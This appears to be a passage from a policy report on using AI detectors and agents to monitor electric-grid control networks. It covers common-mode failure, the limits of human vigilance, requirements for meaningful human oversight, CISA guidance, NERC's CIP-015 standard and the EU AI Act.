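A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several systems fail together. The CrowdStrike update is an example, because otherwise unrelated companies ran the same software. A shared detector can also give all its users the same blind spot, which is harder to discover because nothing crashes.

Suppose ten utilities face the same new attack, and any one detector has a 10% chance of missing it. On average one utility will miss it, whether they all use the same detector or ten different ones. But the risk of a disaster differs greatly:

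| | Average number that miss the attack | Chance that all ten miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent detectors | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared detector | 1 | 1 in 10 |

Ten simultaneous intrusions could do far more harm than ten spread over several years, because a grid that can cope with losing one line may not cope with losing several at once. If the utilities used different detectors, at least one would almost certainly raise an alert and could warn the others.

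Real detection products are often not independent of each other, because developers train them on the same public datasets or build them on the same language model. The five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested with GPT-4.1 all closed the same 26 attack alerts. A utility that buys a second detector for safety should therefore choose one that reads different data or uses a different method, such as a list of permitted connections.

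When utilities use the same detector, a vendor that sees an attack at one customer can send an update to all of them, and a small utility can get a better product than it could build itself. But an attacker who buys the product can search in private for attacks it misses, and those attacks may work against every customer.

### People fail too

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that people are not a dependable backup, and the 2003 blackout supports their view. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about the server failure but told nobody in the control room. At the regional organisation that oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid, an analyst had switched off the automatic start of the state estimator to fix a problem and forgot to switch it back on. Better software might have caught both mistakes.

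*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews studies which find that people cannot sustain effective attention over hours and get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch. Software does not tire in this way. A utility therefore gains little by asking a person to watch traffic all night in case the detector misses something.

Human review can even add no protection. At the utility with detectors at 50 substations and about 290 alerts a shift, one analyst would have about 100 seconds for each alert. If one alert in 277 is real, an analyst who dismissed every alert as false without reading it would be right 99.6% of the time. The company could truthfully report that a person handled every alert and that the decisions were almost always correct, even though the analyst never found an attack.

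This is a strong objection to adding an approval button and calling it oversight, but a weaker argument for removing people, because it also applies to software that closes every alert. In both cases, the utility has to find out how many attacks get through.

### What makes oversight real

A reviewer needs time to examine the evidence and must be able to reject the software's proposals. If an investigation takes 20 minutes, an analyst can complete at most 24 in an eight-hour shift. A utility that sends an analyst 290 alerts per shift has in practice decided to accept the software's judgement on most of them. It could acknowledge this and let the software close low-risk alerts, testing those decisions regularly, so that the analyst has time to investigate the rest.

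The reviewer also needs information that did not come through the detector. Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks and a person checking other records misses 20%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 2%. If the person sees only the detector's alerts, they can't find the attacks it missed, so the pair still misses at least 10%. In 2003 the independent information came from a series of phone calls. In a substation it might come from a meter on a separate connection or a technician's reading.

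A person who disagrees with the software needs the authority to act, because acting is often disruptive. An analyst who wants to disconnect a contractor needs to know that they may do so at night without first finding a manager, and that the company will not punish them for a reasonable mistake. The control room also needs a quick way to undo an automated action that has cut off a substation.

Practice has to include shifts without the AI. The utility could turn off the detector's display for one team, keep it running for another, and stage an intrusion that the first team has to find in the logs. If 12 analysts each work 220 shifts a year and spend one per quarter on such a drill, the drills take up 48 of 2,640 shifts, or 1.8%. At the same time, the control room can practise running a substation whose data link is down, as the operators near Kyiv had to do in 2016.

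A utility that tests an AI agent with recorded attacks can use the same recordings to test its analysts' attention. Similarly, airport X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to a harmless bag to test the screeners. These tests may also help people stay alert, because they see apparent threats more often.

### What the nine agencies advise

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may overlook safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the manual skills they need during an outage. The agencies advise training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses.

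The agencies distinguish AI that recommends actions from AI that acts. Recommendations can go through a company's existing procedure for approving changes. AI that directly influences control requires more caution, because a problem can grow before operators know about it. The agencies also want people involved because taking part in decisions keeps them trained for an emergency. This reason is close to Bainbridge's argument and would apply even if the AI made fewer mistakes than its supervisors.

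The passages on failure are the most relevant to the fifth premise. The agencies want operators to:

- set thresholds of performance and safety below which a process goes back to a non-AI system
- make sure that any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control
- write into their emergency plans how the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it

A utility that followed this advice would have a good case that it was no worse off without its AI. But the guidance is voluntary, and it gives no figures for the thresholds or for how often staff should practise.

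### The US monitoring standard

A standard called CIP-015 will soon require US grid companies to monitor their control networks. The federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to write it because existing rules concentrated on keeping intruders out. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains that those rules left a gap when a vendor or employee with authorised access introduced the threat. The same gap exists when an intruder logs in with a stolen password.

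The standard requires a company to collect data on its network traffic, detect anomalous activity, and evaluate that activity to decide what to do. The company must also keep the data about anomalies until it has finished dealing with them, and protect the data against deletion by an intruder.

NERC deliberately does not prescribe a technology, so a company may use signatures, a learned baseline or several methods together. NERC uses "anomalous" to mean unexpected, undesired, unusual or undetermined. It mentions machine learning as one way to reduce notifications, and it expects many false alarms until the company has tuned its system.

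The requirement to evaluate anomalies is the one that matters for replacing people. It calls for "one or more method(s)" and does not mention a person, though NERC's examples include following a written playbook and consulting operational staff, and NERC elsewhere assumes that analysts will use the data. The standard therefore leaves open whether a person must do the evaluation. A company could argue that an AI agent is a method of evaluation, and an auditor would then have to decide whether the agent really evaluates the activity. The standard does not require the company to block anything automatically.

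NERC allows a plant to suppress some or all alerts while it overhauls a turbine or upgrades its control system, to avoid false alarms. This is risky because attacks can happen during maintenance. The attack on the second Polish plant did, and a plant using NERC's allowance could have had its alerts switched off at such a time. It would be safer to suppress only the alerts that match the planned work and to keep recording everything.

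FERC approved the first version in June 2025 and told NERC to extend it to the systems that control electronic and physical access, such as the servers that check logins and door badges. It approved the revised version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* sets out the dates:

| From 1 October | Sites | What they must monitor |
|---|---|---|
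| 2028 | Control centres | Traffic inside the protected control network |
| 2029 | Control centres | Access-control systems as well |
| 2030 | Other medium-impact sites with outside connections | Traffic inside the protected control network |
| 2031 | The same other sites | Access-control systems as well |

The standard covers systems rated high impact under NERC's rules, and medium-impact systems that can be reached from outside. It leaves out low-impact systems, so small wind and solar farms like those attacked in Poland could remain unmonitored.

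### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets stricter requirements for AI that it classes as high-risk. This includes AI used as a safety component in managing the supply of electricity, meaning one that directly protects the physical infrastructure, or people and property. Under the Act's introductory text, which guides its interpretation, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components.

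A detector that only looks for intruders and alerts analysts therefore falls outside these high-risk rules. It is less clear whether a product that also disconnects equipment to prevent physical damage does, because it may no longer serve cybersecurity alone. Adding an automatic response could change a product's legal class.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, including by overriding their output or stopping them. The company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also calls for these people to be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It does not require a person to approve every action in advance.

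As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses like this one until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Act's current text gives the date that binds a company.

| | Binding? | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CISA and its partners | No | Advised when AI controls equipment |
| CIP-015 | Yes, from October 2028 | Left open |
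| EU AI Act, tool solely for cybersecurity | High-risk duties do not apply | Not under those duties |
| EU AI Act, safety component | Yes, once the duties apply | People must be able to override and stop it |

None of these texts expressly permits a utility to run its whole watch without people, and none clearly forbids it for detection alone.

### Who answers for a failure

Under CIP-015, the grid company is responsible even if a vendor built the detector and an AI agent closed the alert. NERC can enforce the standard under FERC's supervision, and FERC can enforce it independently. A contract may let the company recover money from the vendor, but the company must still show an auditor how it evaluated the activity. It must keep evidence of compliance for at least three years, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

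FERC's auditors found in 2026 that companies increasingly use AI tools in their control environments and generally control them, though they handle the tools' access in different ways, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Answering for a tool is harder when the product changes. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* warns that a vendor can add features or replace the model behind the same product name without anyone at the utility requesting a change. Changing the point at which a person must approve an action can turn a tool that advises into one that acts, so a utility should review that change as carefully as a new purchase.

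Regulators may also overlook risks that no single company carries. The same audits found two cases in which one outside organisation controlled power plants for several companies from a single control centre. Each company rated its systems as low impact, although together they met the criteria for medium impact. A detector shared by dozens of small utilities could create a similar problem. Each utility might reasonably judge that its dependence on the product matters little to the grid, and nobody would have to assess what happens if the product fails at all of them at once.
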